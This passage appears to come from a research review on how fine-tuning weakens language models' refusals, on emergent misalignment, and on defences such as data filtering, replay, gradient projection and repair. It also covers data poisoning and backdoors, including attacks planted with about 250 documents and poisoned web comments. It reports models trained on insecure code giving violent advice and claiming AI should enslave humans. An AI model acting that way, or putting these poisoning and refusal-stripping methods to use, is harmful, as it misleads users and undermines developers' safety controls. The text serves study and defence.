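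Results from Guo and colleagues only partly support that last prediction. They gave Llama-3.1-8B extra refusal training before fine-tuning it on 100 harmless examples. After fine-tuning, the harmful-answer rate was 75.4% for the model without extra refusal training, 85.7% with 256 extra examples, and 59.6% with about 10,000.

In the same experiments, Llama-3.1-8B lost far more than its refusals after full fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples. Its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, dropped from 68.6% to 28.0%, close to guessing. But general forgetting can't explain the rise in harmful answers with LoRA, which trains only a small add-on. After 5,000 examples, the LoRA-trained model's harmful-answer rate had risen from 6.2% to 44.8%, even though it still scored 65.3% on MMLU.

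### Harmless examples that push the wrong way

So far the content of the harmless data has hardly come into it. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, asked whether some examples do more damage than others. A training step on one example $z$ also changes the model's error on any other example $z'$. For a small step of size $\eta$, the error on $z'$ falls by about

$$\eta\,\nabla\ell(z)\cdot\nabla\ell(z')$$

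The product is large when the two gradients point the same way. If $z$ is a harmless list of tips and $z'$ is a harmful answer formatted as a similar list, training on $z$ may make $z'$ more likely.

In one study, researchers ranked harmless examples by how closely they resembled harmful ones, in their gradients or in the model's internal states, and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on sets of 100. After training on a random selection from Alpaca, the model's harmful-answer rate was 13.0%. After training on the selection closest to harmful examples, it was 71.0%, slightly higher than after training on 100 openly harmful examples. Many of the damaging examples were lists, bullet points or maths problems. The selections also weakened refusals in Llama-2-13B, so the effect isn't limited to one model.

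*Benign Samples Matter!* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) links the return of harmful answers to outliers, harmless examples that lie far from what the aligned model usually produces. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning weakens refusals more when the new data resemble the data used for alignment. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that harmless data do great damage to safety if they train a general shift from refusing to answering.

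The choice of training examples explains only part of the harm. Guo and colleagues repeated the ranking on Llama-3.1-8B and trained it on the 100 examples ranked least harmful. The harmful-answer rate still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for a random selection. In the earlier work on Llama-2, the least harmful selection led to a rate of only 3.8%. The two teams trained in much the same way, so the difference probably comes from the models and the tests. Avoiding bad examples seems to reduce the damage in both models, but even the least harmful selection did a lot of damage to the newer one.

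Findings about maths conflict as well. Maths problems were more damaging than general instructions in experiments by He and colleagues, and *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B after training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Cao and colleagues, however, trained Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and found its refusals intact. These results don't support a general rule that training on maths is either dangerous or safe.

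### Selecting examples by the size of their gradient

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, by Thong Bach and colleagues, uses a simpler measure that needs no harmful examples for comparison. For each training example they compute the length of its gradient:

$$G_i = \lVert \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x_i,y_i;\theta)\rVert_2$$

A large $G_i$ means that the model must change a lot to fit the example. They suspected that such examples undo alignment, because these are the ones where the aligned model's own answer differs most from the answer it is supposed to learn.

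To check this, they selected 3,000 of Dolly's 15,000 examples in three ways and fine-tuned on each set. Qwen2.5-7B started with a harmful-answer rate of 2.1%. Training on the examples with the largest gradients raised it to 18.4%, on a random selection to 12.7%, and on examples with gradients near the median to 5.8%. The order was the same for Llama-3.1-8B, at 15.1%, 9.8% and 4.9%. Training on the large-gradient examples also left both models' word probabilities closer to those of the original pretrained model than training on the near-median examples did, as the elasticity theory predicts.

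The large-gradient examples had ordinary content. Many were classification tasks or questions about a given passage. Their answers averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with about 55 for the medium group and 202 for the small-gradient group. Bach and colleagues attribute the large gradients to a format mismatch, because a model that usually writes full paragraphs has to learn to answer in a few words.

In each batch of training examples, the program first drops those with an unusually high or low error, about a third of the batch. It then computes gradients for the rest and trains only on the examples whose gradients are closest to the median, normally a fifth of the original batch.

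The main experiment trained three models on four tasks in a row: general instructions, maths, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table gives the harmful-answer rate on 520 harmful requests, averaged over the four stages.

| Model | All examples | Random selection | Medium gradients | Small gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% | 8.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% | 13.3% |
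| Qwen3-4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% | 3.0% |

Selecting examples at random already reduces harmful answers somewhat, presumably because the model trains on less data, so only the further drop is due to selecting them by gradient size. Examples with small gradients preserve refusals best, but they lower task accuracy by 0.8 to 1.9 points compared with medium ones, so the team recommends medium gradients. With these, average task accuracy rose from 59.1% to 60.9% in Qwen2.5 and from 54.2% to 58.1% in Qwen3, and stayed about the same in Llama. The method needs 51% more computation. Harmful-answer rates also varied widely between stages, especially for Llama, so some stages were worse than the averages suggest.

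Simply capping the size of each training step did much less, lowering the rate for Qwen2.5 only to 31.2%. Bach and colleagues conclude that the kind of example matters as well as the size of the step.

Their explanation in terms of format is open to some doubt, because an average over 11 tokens is noisier than one over 200, so short answers tend to have large gradients whatever they contain. He and colleagues found this in their own work and corrected for length, and Guan and colleagues also report a length bias in the outlier score they started from. The selection rule may work even if the explanation is partly an artefact of the measure. But a developer who used it for a product that needs short answers, such as a system that sorts customer complaints, would filter out much of what the model has to learn.

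### A narrow bad habit that spreads

All of these explanations concern a model that stops refusing. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports a different failure. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began to give harmful answers to ordinary questions unrelated to programming, including violent advice and claims that AI should enslave humans.

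On selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned in this way, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. For GPT-4.1, a later model, about 50% were. Weaker models hardly showed the effect.

Fine-tuning on code is not enough to cause the misalignment, since a model trained in much the same way on secure code did not become misaligned. Neither did a model trained on the same insecure code in conversations where the user had asked for it, for example for teaching. A model trained to comply with harmful requests did comply with them, but didn't show the same broad misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learns from the apparent intent behind the answers. A malicious assistant would slip a security flaw into someone's program without telling them, so a model trained on such answers may learn to act like a malicious assistant in general.

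Forgetting can't explain this effect, which also appeared in a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that had no alignment training to forget. A model that had only forgotten its refusals would comply with harmful requests, but the models trained on insecure code still refused most of them and gave harmful answers to innocent questions. Such models could easily pass a test that consists only of harmful requests, like most of those above.

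In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice also raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues compared models' internal states before and after narrow training. The shifts on training questions overlapped considerably with those on unrelated test questions, which fits the idea that narrow training causes one general change that affects all answers. Data that looks harmless can also misalign a model. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that a model can become misaligned from training on number sequences that a misaligned model generated, even after researchers remove numbers with bad associations.

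### How the explanations fit together

Most explanations for why models stop refusing harmful requests describe different parts of one process. Pretraining supplies the harmful knowledge. Refusal training leaves that knowledge in place and mainly adds a link between recognising a harmful request and opening with a refusal. Fine-tuning on general instructions weakens that link by rewarding the model for opening every reply with an answer. Some examples weaken it faster than others, and with enough training the model starts to forget other things too. Cao and colleagues' measurements fit this account well, since the change they found occurs exactly where the model chooses its first word.

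The explanations do conflict on which data are dangerous. If short answers were the main problem, medical exam questions would probably have done more harm than Cao and colleagues found. If the main problem were resemblance to harmful examples, training on the least similar examples should have left Llama-3.1-8B nearly unharmed. The choice of remedy depends on which explanation is right, because filtering examples makes sense only if a few of them cause most of the damage. Broad misalignment needs a separate explanation, because in that case the model learns something new from what the data imply.

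Nearly all the evidence on lost refusals comes from small models. The work on first words used models with about 7 billion weights, the gradient studies used models with 4 to 13 billion, and the probe studies used models with up to 32 billion. GPT-3.5 Turbo is the main exception, and OpenAI hasn't published its size. After training on general instructions weakened their refusals, the largest Qwen3 model, Qwen3-32B, complied with 13% to 22% of harmful requests, and the smallest, Qwen3-8B, complied with 23% to 34%. But broad misalignment was strongest in the most capable models that Betley and colleagues tested, so a developer can't count on a larger model being safer to update.

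## How can a model be updated without losing its refusals?

A developer can protect refusals at several points in an update. Before training, it can remove examples that are likely to weaken them. During training, it can mix in examples of refusals, penalize departures from the earlier model or alter individual training steps. After training, it can repair the model. Many of these methods come from continual learning, the study of how to train a model on one task after another without losing the earlier ones. Researchers treat refusal as the first task and the customer's data as the second.

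### Cleaning the data

Suppose a company wants to fine-tune a model on its old customer-service chats, some of which contain abuse. A list of banned words would catch insults but miss politely worded prejudice. Zhao and colleagues proposed ForgetFilter, which instead filters data using the model's behaviour during training. They had noticed that a model trained on mixed data, and then on safe examples, forgets the unsafe part of the mixed data much faster than the rest. They attribute this to the unsafe examples contradicting the safe ones, whereas a reading exercise or a geography question has little to do with them.

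The procedure has five steps:

1. Save a checkpoint of the aligned model.
2. Train the model on all the mixed data.
3. Train the resulting model on safe examples, for 1,000 steps by default.
4. Measure how much the model has forgotten of each mixed example, and remove the examples it has forgotten most.
5. Return to the checkpoint and train it on what remains.

The forgetting rate of an example with prompt $x$ and answer $y$ is

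$$r(t,x,y) = s\left(f(x,\theta^{t_0}),y\right) - s\left(f(x,\theta^{t}),y\right)$$

where $f(x,\theta)$ is the answer that the model generates with weights $\theta$. The weights are $\theta^{t_0}$ just before the safe training and $\theta^t$ after $t$ steps of it. The score $s$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many words the generated answer shares with $y$. ForgetFilter removes every example with a rate above 0.1. With invented scores, three of the company's chats might come out like this:

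| Answer in the chat | Score before safe training | Score after | Forgetting rate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States a delivery time | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.04 | Keep |
| Insults a customer | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.55 | Remove |
| Curtly declines a refund | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.15 | Remove |

The third answer is harmless, so removing it is a mistake. Zhao and colleagues measured such errors with the F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe examples that a filter finds with the share of its removals that are correct. When half of the mixed data was unsafe, ForgetFilter scored 90.6% for biased examples, 84.7% for toxic ones and 72.2% for harmful ones. When a quarter was unsafe, the scores were 82.3%, 81.2% and 68.7%. They did not test smaller shares, and a company's real chats probably contain far less unsafe content than a quarter, so the filter may well do worse in practice.

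They then tested fine-tuned LLaMA-7B models. Training on unfiltered data raised the bias score from 0 to 0.57 and, in a separate run, the toxicity score from 0.03 to 0.45. With the filter, the scores were 0.08 and 0.11, and the model answered reading-comprehension questions slightly better. Training on safe examples after the update lowered bias and toxicity further, to 0.01 and 0.05, but the reading score fell by 6.7 points in the bias run and 8.5 points in the toxicity run. The team did not run this test for harmfulness because they had no reliable automatic way to measure it. For harmful content, which matters most to refusals, the evidence therefore covers only how well the filter sorts examples.

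The strongest argument for cleaning data before training comes from an experiment that alternated between training on the same biased data and training on safe data. The safe training removed the bias each time, but it came back at once in each new round of biased data and grew worse over time. Filtering the data kept bias low throughout.

The filter depends on having the right kind of safe examples. When the team used unbiased answers to look for toxic ones, the model forgot approximately 19% of the toxic material, roughly the same as for unrelated data. With non-toxic answers, it forgot approximately 60%. A company therefore has to know in advance what kind of bad content its data might contain.

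ForgetFilter also looks for unsafe examples, but refusals can erode even when the training data contains none. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to find the harmless-looking examples that cause this. They took 100 harmful requests, each paired with a compliant answer and a refusal, and averaged the difference between the model's internal states on the two answers. This average gives a direction of compliance. A training example scores high if its answer lies further along that direction than the model's own answer would. They removed the highest-scoring fifth of 10,000 examples and fine-tuned on the rest. The table shows harmful-answer rates on one of their three tests.

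| Model | Data | Before fine-tuning | After, unfiltered | After, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Alpaca | 12.75% | 23.75% | 14.25% |
| Llama-3-8B | Dolly | 12.75% | 79.00% | 60.00% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Alpaca | 11.00% | 61.75% | 32.50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Dolly | 11.00% | 80.50% | 47.00% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alpaca | 9.50% | 61.75% | 26.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Dolly | 9.50% | 78.50% | 51.25% |

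DataShield beat four rival filters in all six cases, but it brought the rate of harmful answers back near its level before fine-tuning in only one. A much stricter selection works, but the developer would have to discard most of its data. After training on just the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples, Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to 2% of requests or fewer, which is better than before fine-tuning.

As the previous section described, Guo and colleagues ran into a similar limit when they selected examples by gradient. Researchers also disagree about what a filter should measure. Zhang and colleagues argue that gradients are too noisy to identify the damaging examples accurately, whereas *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* uses them to select examples. *Antibody* (2026) cites an attack that disguises harmful examples so that they pass a filter, which is a reason not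 to rely on filtering alone.

### Mixing in refusals

Replay means adding examples from earlier training to the new data. To protect refusals, a developer adds harmful requests paired with suitable refusals. When Zhao and colleagues tried this with data that still contained the unsafe examples, toxicity fell only from 0.45 to 0.43. Replay works much better when the new data are harmless, though the result depends on what the model learns from the replayed examples.

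Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, separated two possibilities. Training can push the model towards an answer that the developer supplies, or towards whatever the earlier model would have produced. They wrote both into one formula:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \beta\,L_{\text{supplied}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{match}}$$

$L_{\text{supplied}}$ is the ordinary training error on the supplied answers. $L_{\text{match}}$ is the average squared difference between the new and earlier models' scores for each possible next token. Setting $\alpha$ and $\beta$ each to 0 or 1 gives four kinds of training.

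Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B were fine-tuned on three tasks in a row: completing code, summarizing German news and answering science questions. Each stage mixed 500 replay examples into 5,000 new ones. The replay examples were 350 harmful requests paired with refusals and 150 harmless requests that sounded harmful, paired with helpful answers. The results are averages over three task orders.

| Training | Mistral: harmful answers | Mistral: harmless requests refused | Llama: harmful answers | Llama: harmless requests refused |
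|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| No replay | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Supplied answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Matching the earlier model | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Supplied answers nearly eliminated harmful ones, but they made Mistral refuse two thirds of the harmless requests in this test. Those requests are deliberately hard, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals. On an easier set, the refusal rate still rose from 4.8% for both models to 28.0% for Mistral and 24.9% for Llama.

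Like any method that rewards retention, matching also preserves the starting model's faults. Mistral answered about half of the harmful requests before fine-tuning and continued to do so afterward. A developer has good reason to prefer matching if it is satisfied with its starting model, but will otherwise need to supply refusals.

A developer who checks only task performance would miss all of this. Mistral's code-completion score stayed between 53.2 and 54.1 under all four kinds of training. The mix of replay examples offers some control over refusals, at least for Mistral. In the two task orders tested, making half of the replay examples harmless lowered needless refusals on the hard set by 11 to 15 points but raised harmful answers by 1 to 6 points.

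Which refusals the developer replays may also matter. *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* (2025) found that fine-tuning on partly harmful data makes models forget some safety examples consistently sooner than others, whatever the amount of harmful data. It would be sensible to replay the sooner-forgotten examples first.

### Staying close to the earlier model

Instead of replaying examples, a developer can add a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its earlier version. Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, applies the penalty to the weights themselves:

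$$E_{\text{total}} = E_{\text{task}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,(F_1 d_1^2 + F_2 d_2^2 + \dots)$$

$E_{\text{task}}$ is the error on the customer's data, $d_i$ is how far weight $i$ has moved from its value in the aligned model, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. $F_i$ estimates how sensitive the safety error is to that weight. With $\lambda = 2$, moving a weight by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the penalty if its $F_i$ is 10, but only 0.001 if its $F_i$ is 0.1. The model can therefore learn the new task mostly by changing weights that have little effect on refusals, if there are enough of them.

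Learning without Forgetting (LwF) lets the weights change freely but penalizes changes in the model's internal states as it reads the customer's examples. The penalty is computed only on these examples, so the developer does not need to store any safety data. If the examples contain no harmful requests, however, the penalty protects refusals only indirectly. The penalty on the first five tokens of an answer, mentioned in the previous section, is a more targeted version of the same idea.

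### Removing the harmful part of a training step

Gradient projection works on individual training steps. The program computes one gradient for the error on the new task and another for the error on a set of stored refusals. If a step for the task would raise the error on the refusals, the program removes the part of the step that would raise it.

An example with only two weights shows how. Let the safety gradient be $s = (1,0)$ and the task gradient $g = (-3,4)$. Training moves against the task gradient, so a step of size $\eta$ changes the weights by $-\eta g = (3\eta,-4\eta)$. The safety error then changes by about

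$$s\cdot(-\eta g) = 1\cdot 3\eta + 0\cdot(-4\eta) = 3\eta$$

In other words, it rises at a rate of 3. Projection subtracts from $g$ its component along $s$:

$$g' = g - \frac{g\cdot s}{\lVert s\rVert^2}\,s = (-3,4) - (-3)(1,0) = (0,4)$$

A step against $g'$ changes only the second weight, and $s\cdot(-\eta g') = 0$. The model still learns the task, but more slowly. The original step lowers the task error at a rate of $g\cdot g = 25$, while the projected step lowers it at a rate of $g\cdot g' = 16$. If the task gradient had been $(3,4)$, the original step would have lowered both errors, and the program would not have changed it.

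The rise in safety error is zero only to first order, that is, as long as the error is linear in the weights. Suppose that near the current weights the error is $x + 2y^2$, where $x$ and $y$ are the changes in the two weights. Its gradient at the start is still $(1,0)$. A projected step with $\eta = 0.01$ moves $y$ to $-0.04$ and raises the safety error by 0.0032. That is about a tenth of the rise without projection, but an update consists of many such steps. The safety gradient has also changed to $(1,-0.16)$, so the program has to keep recomputing it. The stored refusals also have to represent every harmful request that users might make.

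### One update, six methods

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) compared these approaches under the same conditions in *Unforgotten Safety*. They first trained LLaMA2-7B on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that sounded harmful. They then fine-tuned it on one of three tasks: solving school maths problems, judging whether film reviews are positive, or writing Python code. The percentages show how many answers were harmful, averaged over three tests, and how many results on the task were correct.

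| Method | Maths: harmful | Maths: correct | Reviews: harmful | Reviews: correct | Code: harmful | Code: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 6.2% | 95.4% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| Matching stored outputs (DER) | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.7% | 94.4% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| Replay with small unlearning steps (Refresh) | 0.2% | 22.0% | 0.2% | 87.3% | 0.0% | 20.1% |
| Gradient projection (A-GEM) | 0.9% | 22.6% | 1.6% | 95.4% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
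| Penalty on weights (EWC) | 44.8% | 23.8% | 1.6% | 92.2% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| Penalty on internal states (LwF) | 2.7% | 20.4% | 2.1% | 94.5% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| Merging two models (MagMax) | 16.0% | 22.8% | 2.2% | 90.4% | 9.3% | 14.6% |

MagMax acts after training. For each weight, it keeps whichever change was larger, the one from safety training or the one from the task.

The three methods that store safety examples protected refusals best, but they also reduced task performance, sometimes noticeably. With DER, the model solved 22.0% of the maths problems instead of 24.8%. That is a drop of 2.8 percentage points, but more than a tenth of the problems it could otherwise have solved. EWC failed to protect refusals on maths, and on code it more than halved the number of correct programs.

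Projection has the best figures in the table overall, but Alssum and colleagues recommend DER because of the results when a tenth of the customer's data was harmful. In that test, the harmful-answer rate on maths was 76.7% with ordinary fine-tuning, 16.6% with projection and 2.3% with DER. With LwF it was 2.7%, but it rose to 55.6% when a fifth of the data was harmful. DER also worked on other models, cutting the rate on maths from 83.7% to 7.1% for Mistral-7B and from 78.8% to 4.0% for Gemma-2B. It needed few stored examples. With 50 instead of 250, the rate for LLaMA2-7B rose only from 2.3% to 3.5%.

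DER is the same matching method that left Mistral answering nearly half of all harmful requests in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments. The two results are compatible because the models started out differently. Alssum and colleagues had just trained theirs to refuse, so there was a lot of refusal behavior to preserve, whereas Ruellan and Benavides-Prado started from a released Mistral model that was already fairly compliant with harmful requests.

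After fine-tuning with DER on the partly harmful maths data, the model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, compared with 3.0% with LwF and 1.3% with ordinary fine-tuning.

### A series of updates

Protection that survives one update may still weaken over several. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law and code in turn, with 5,000 examples for each, and later added finance and science.

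One method extends gradient projection from one direction to several. Using 500 safety examples, it finds the directions in the add-on's weights to which safe behaviour is most sensitive. About eight directions per layer account for 90% of the effect. During training, it removes the part of each task gradient that lies in those directions, less strictly in layers that matter less to safety. It also penalizes changes in the model's outputs on the safety examples. After training on each domain, it measures refusals on 200 harmful requests and briefly retrains the model if they have dropped by more than 5%. It then updates the set of directions, because the weights have changed.

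The safety score below averages refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness and freedom from social bias, so it can't be read as a harmful-answer rate.

| Method | Start | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| Mixing in 10% safety data | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeGrad (projection alone) | 91.4 | 84.1 | 76.2 | 67.4 | 60.5 | 54.3 |
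| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

After training on three domains, SafeAnchor's average task score was 61.4, compared with 62.7 for ordinary LoRA. Its softer treatment of less important layers helps, since strict projection without the other components scored 58.3. Mistral-7B showed the same pattern, with SafeAnchor scoring 82.6 on safety and 63.8 on tasks, compared with 39.2 and 65.3 for ordinary LoRA. Under an automated attack, the Llama model adapted with SafeAnchor refused 78.4% of harmful requests, compared with 31.2% for the one adapted with ordinary LoRA.

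These are good results, but the rate of decline matters as much as the scores themselves. SafeAnchor loses about two points per update. If that continued, it would lose about 40 points over twenty updates, and the model's score would be not far above what ordinary fine-tuning leaves after three. Guo, Wu and Yiu also point out that a long series of updates could eventually use up the directions that are free for new learning, though they saw no sign of this after five domains.

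Studies disagree on how much the order of the updates matters. In SafeAnchor's tests, ordinary LoRA ended with a score between 40.5 and 44.9 in all six possible orders. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that, without protection, Llama-3-8B ended with a harmful-answer rate between 19.6% and 52.1% depending on the order, with the highest rate when science questions came last. The tasks and measures differ, which may explain the disagreement, but a developer would be unwise to test only one order.

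SafeAnchor used none of its eight benchmarks to count refusals of harmless requests. Other methods that protect refusals tend to increase these unnecessary refusals, so SafeAnchor may leave a model less useful than its task scores indicate.

### Repair and retraining

A provider that does not control the training can still adjust the finished model. Safe LoRA compares the aligned model with its unaligned predecessor to find the directions in which alignment changed the weights. If an add-on departs too far from these directions, Safe LoRA projects it back onto them. It did poorly in later tests. Alssum and colleagues still measured harmful-answer rates of 24.4% to 72.4% when a tenth of the data was harmful. In the three-task experiments, it lowered Llama's rate from 38.3% to 20.3% but raised refusals of harmless requests from 11.1% to 43.7%, and it did not help Mistral. However, the researchers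 had not tuned it for each model, and a stricter setting did help Mistral in the one task order they tried.

Refusals can also become inadequate because people find new ways around them. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) sets one model to devise attacks and another to resist them. The attacking model starts from ideas in published research and learns from its own successes and failures. The team collects the successful attacks, pairs them with refusals and trains the defending model on them, along with ordinary helpful conversations, before starting the next round.

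An attack counted as successful if at least one of eight attempts got a harmful answer. Before any retraining, the attacker succeeded on 73% of its goals. The first retraining cut this to 4%, the attacker then raised it to 9%, and the second retraining cut it to 7%. The success rate of one attack that the team had kept out of training fell more slowly, from 100% to 96% and then to 38%.

Average performance on eleven standard tests barely changed, from 56.2% before to 56.3% after, but some individual scores changed more. Programming improved on one test from 28.7% to 42.7%, while school maths fell from 75.4% to 68.5% and following detailed instructions fell from 60.1% to 54.1%. To avoid needless refusals, the team trained the defender on a well-known set of harmless requests that sound harmful, so this set can no longer serve as an independent check.

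In each round, the team retrains the original defending model on the attacks collected so far, instead of continuing from the latest version. This limits forgetting, but each new defending model would lack whatever customers had added by fine-tuning. A provider with many customers would have to repeat all their updates, which could weaken the new refusals.

### What the provider has to control

Nearly all of these methods assume that a customer uploads data and the provider runs the training. The provider can then filter the data, add refusals, compute safety gradients and decide whether to release the result. The customer has little reason to object if the task score drops by a point or two, but may well object if the model declines reasonable requests.

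Even a provider in this position may not control every training setting. *Antibody* notes that some defences work only with certain settings, such as the size of the training steps, which customers often want to choose themselves. Defences also use extra computing power. ForgetFilter trains the model three times to complete one update. SafeAnchor makes each training step take about 18% longer and needs about 12 more minutes per domain to find the safety directions, which is modest for a model with 7 billion weights. None of the experiments with updates used a model with more than 9 billion weights, so it is still unknown how much computing power the defences would need, and how well they would work, on the much larger models that companies sell.

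With open-weight models, the person doing the fine-tuning decides whether to use any protection. A hospital adapting such a model for its staff might mix a few hundred refusals into the training data, because it benefits from keeping the model's refusals. But someone who wants to remove them can run ordinary fine-tuning, and the original developer cannot add a penalty or a projection to training on another person's computer.

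## What happens when the data in an update are corrupted?

After an update, a model can still refuse everything it refused before and yet have learned something false from the new data. Preventing this means protecting data integrity, which requires that the data are the ones the developer intended to use, that nobody has altered them, and that nobody planted them to mislead. Suppose a clinic updates its assistant with a table of drug doses. The first condition fails if an employee picks last year's table by mistake, and the second fails if an intruder changes a figure on the clinic's server. The third fails if the supplier deliberately put a wrong dose in the table before selling it. In that case the clinic trains on exactly the file it ordered, and the model still learns the wrong dose.

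### Accidents, falsehoods and poisoning

Data can become unreliable without an attacker. *AI Data Security* (2025), written by the US National Security Agency with other American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies, gives the example of a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) reports that genuine but outdated documents, retrieved from outside the model, can make it give wrong answers to questions it would otherwise get right. A model asked to spot such documents may also flag current ones. In one test, Llama-8B labelled all 87 outdated documents as superseded, but also 39 of 87 up-to-date ones.

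Other falsehoods begin as attempts to persuade people. For example, someone fills comment sections with claims that one vaccine is better than another, and a web crawler later collects the pages for a training set. In data poisoning, the attacker targets the model itself. Training works the same way in both cases, because each step makes the text more probable regardless of who wrote it or why.

The difference does matter for detection. The NSA and its partners suggest that a slow loss of accuracy probably comes from natural changes in the data, and an abrupt loss from an attack. This test is reasonable for crude sabotage but fails for a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. A model with a backdoor can score normally on every test that lacks the trigger.

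### 250 documents

Earlier work on poisoning assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The models generally saw about 20 tokens of text per weight. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through that text. These documents trained the models to produce gibberish after a trigger, a fairly harmless behaviour that is easy to measure before a model can follow instructions.

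The researchers measured the attack's effect by perplexity, the exponential of the average error per token, which is very high for random text. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

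The same pattern appeared when the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to drop its refusals in the presence of a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference for a given number of poisoned ones. *SilentCall* (2026) found the same in 161 fine-tuning runs of Qwen3-4B, with a backdoor in an agent's tool use. Near the threshold, whether the backdoor took hold depended on the random seed, and it could not be detected from the training error.

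An attack that needs a fixed number of corrupted documents is harder to defend against than one that needs a fixed share of the training text. If 250 documents are always enough, training on more text only gives the attacker more places to plant them and the developer more to search. If the attack instead needed 0.1% of the training text, it would take about 7,000 documents of the length used here for the smallest model's 12 billion tokens and about 155,000 for the largest model's 260 billion, so developers could expect some protection from training on more text.

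This also weakens the case for some of the agencies' guidance, published five months before the study. It recommends that, if there are few poisoned samples, clean data be added until it outnumbers them and the model "forgets" them. But the largest models in the study saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest and learned the backdoor just as well, probably because ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger and so doesn't contradict the poisoned documents.

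A model's general quality behaves differently. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share $\varepsilon$ of the training tokens and measured the relative increase $\Delta$ in perplexity on clean text. It roughly followed

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where $C$ and $a$ depend on the model's size and how far training has progressed. Someone who wants to make a model worse at everything therefore still has to corrupt a substantial share of the data.

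The 250-document result has limits, several of which the researchers acknowledge. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and more complex behaviours may need more documents. The researchers did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Models with 13 billion weights are also small by current standards. The researchers put the documents straight into the training set, so the experiment does not show how easily an outsider could get them in.

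Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated that last step for public comments, using stored copies of web pages so as not to post anything on real sites. They multiplied the probabilities that a page has comments, that a comment survives conversion to plain text, and that the page then passes the quality filters:

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

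Nearly all attempts would fail, but the estimated 0.13% of documents is about twice Wikipedia's share of the dataset studied. The estimate may be too high, because some sites block automated comments in ways that are not visible in a stored page.

### Does later clean training remove the effect?

The evidence is mixed on whether later training on clean data removes the effects of corrupted data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with up to 7 billion weights on text that was 0.1% poisoned, then gave them ordinary instruction and preference training on clean data. Three of the four planted behaviours persisted: producing gibberish after a trigger, repeating the private contents of a prompt after a trigger, and giving false or biased answers without any trigger. The false or biased answers would affect anyone who asked, for example,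 whether Texas is larger than California.

The fourth behaviour, answering harmful requests after a trigger, did not measurably survive safety training. This training deals with harmful requests directly, which may explain why it overwrote this behaviour and not the others. The researchers also suspect that their models were too weak to learn such a complex behaviour.

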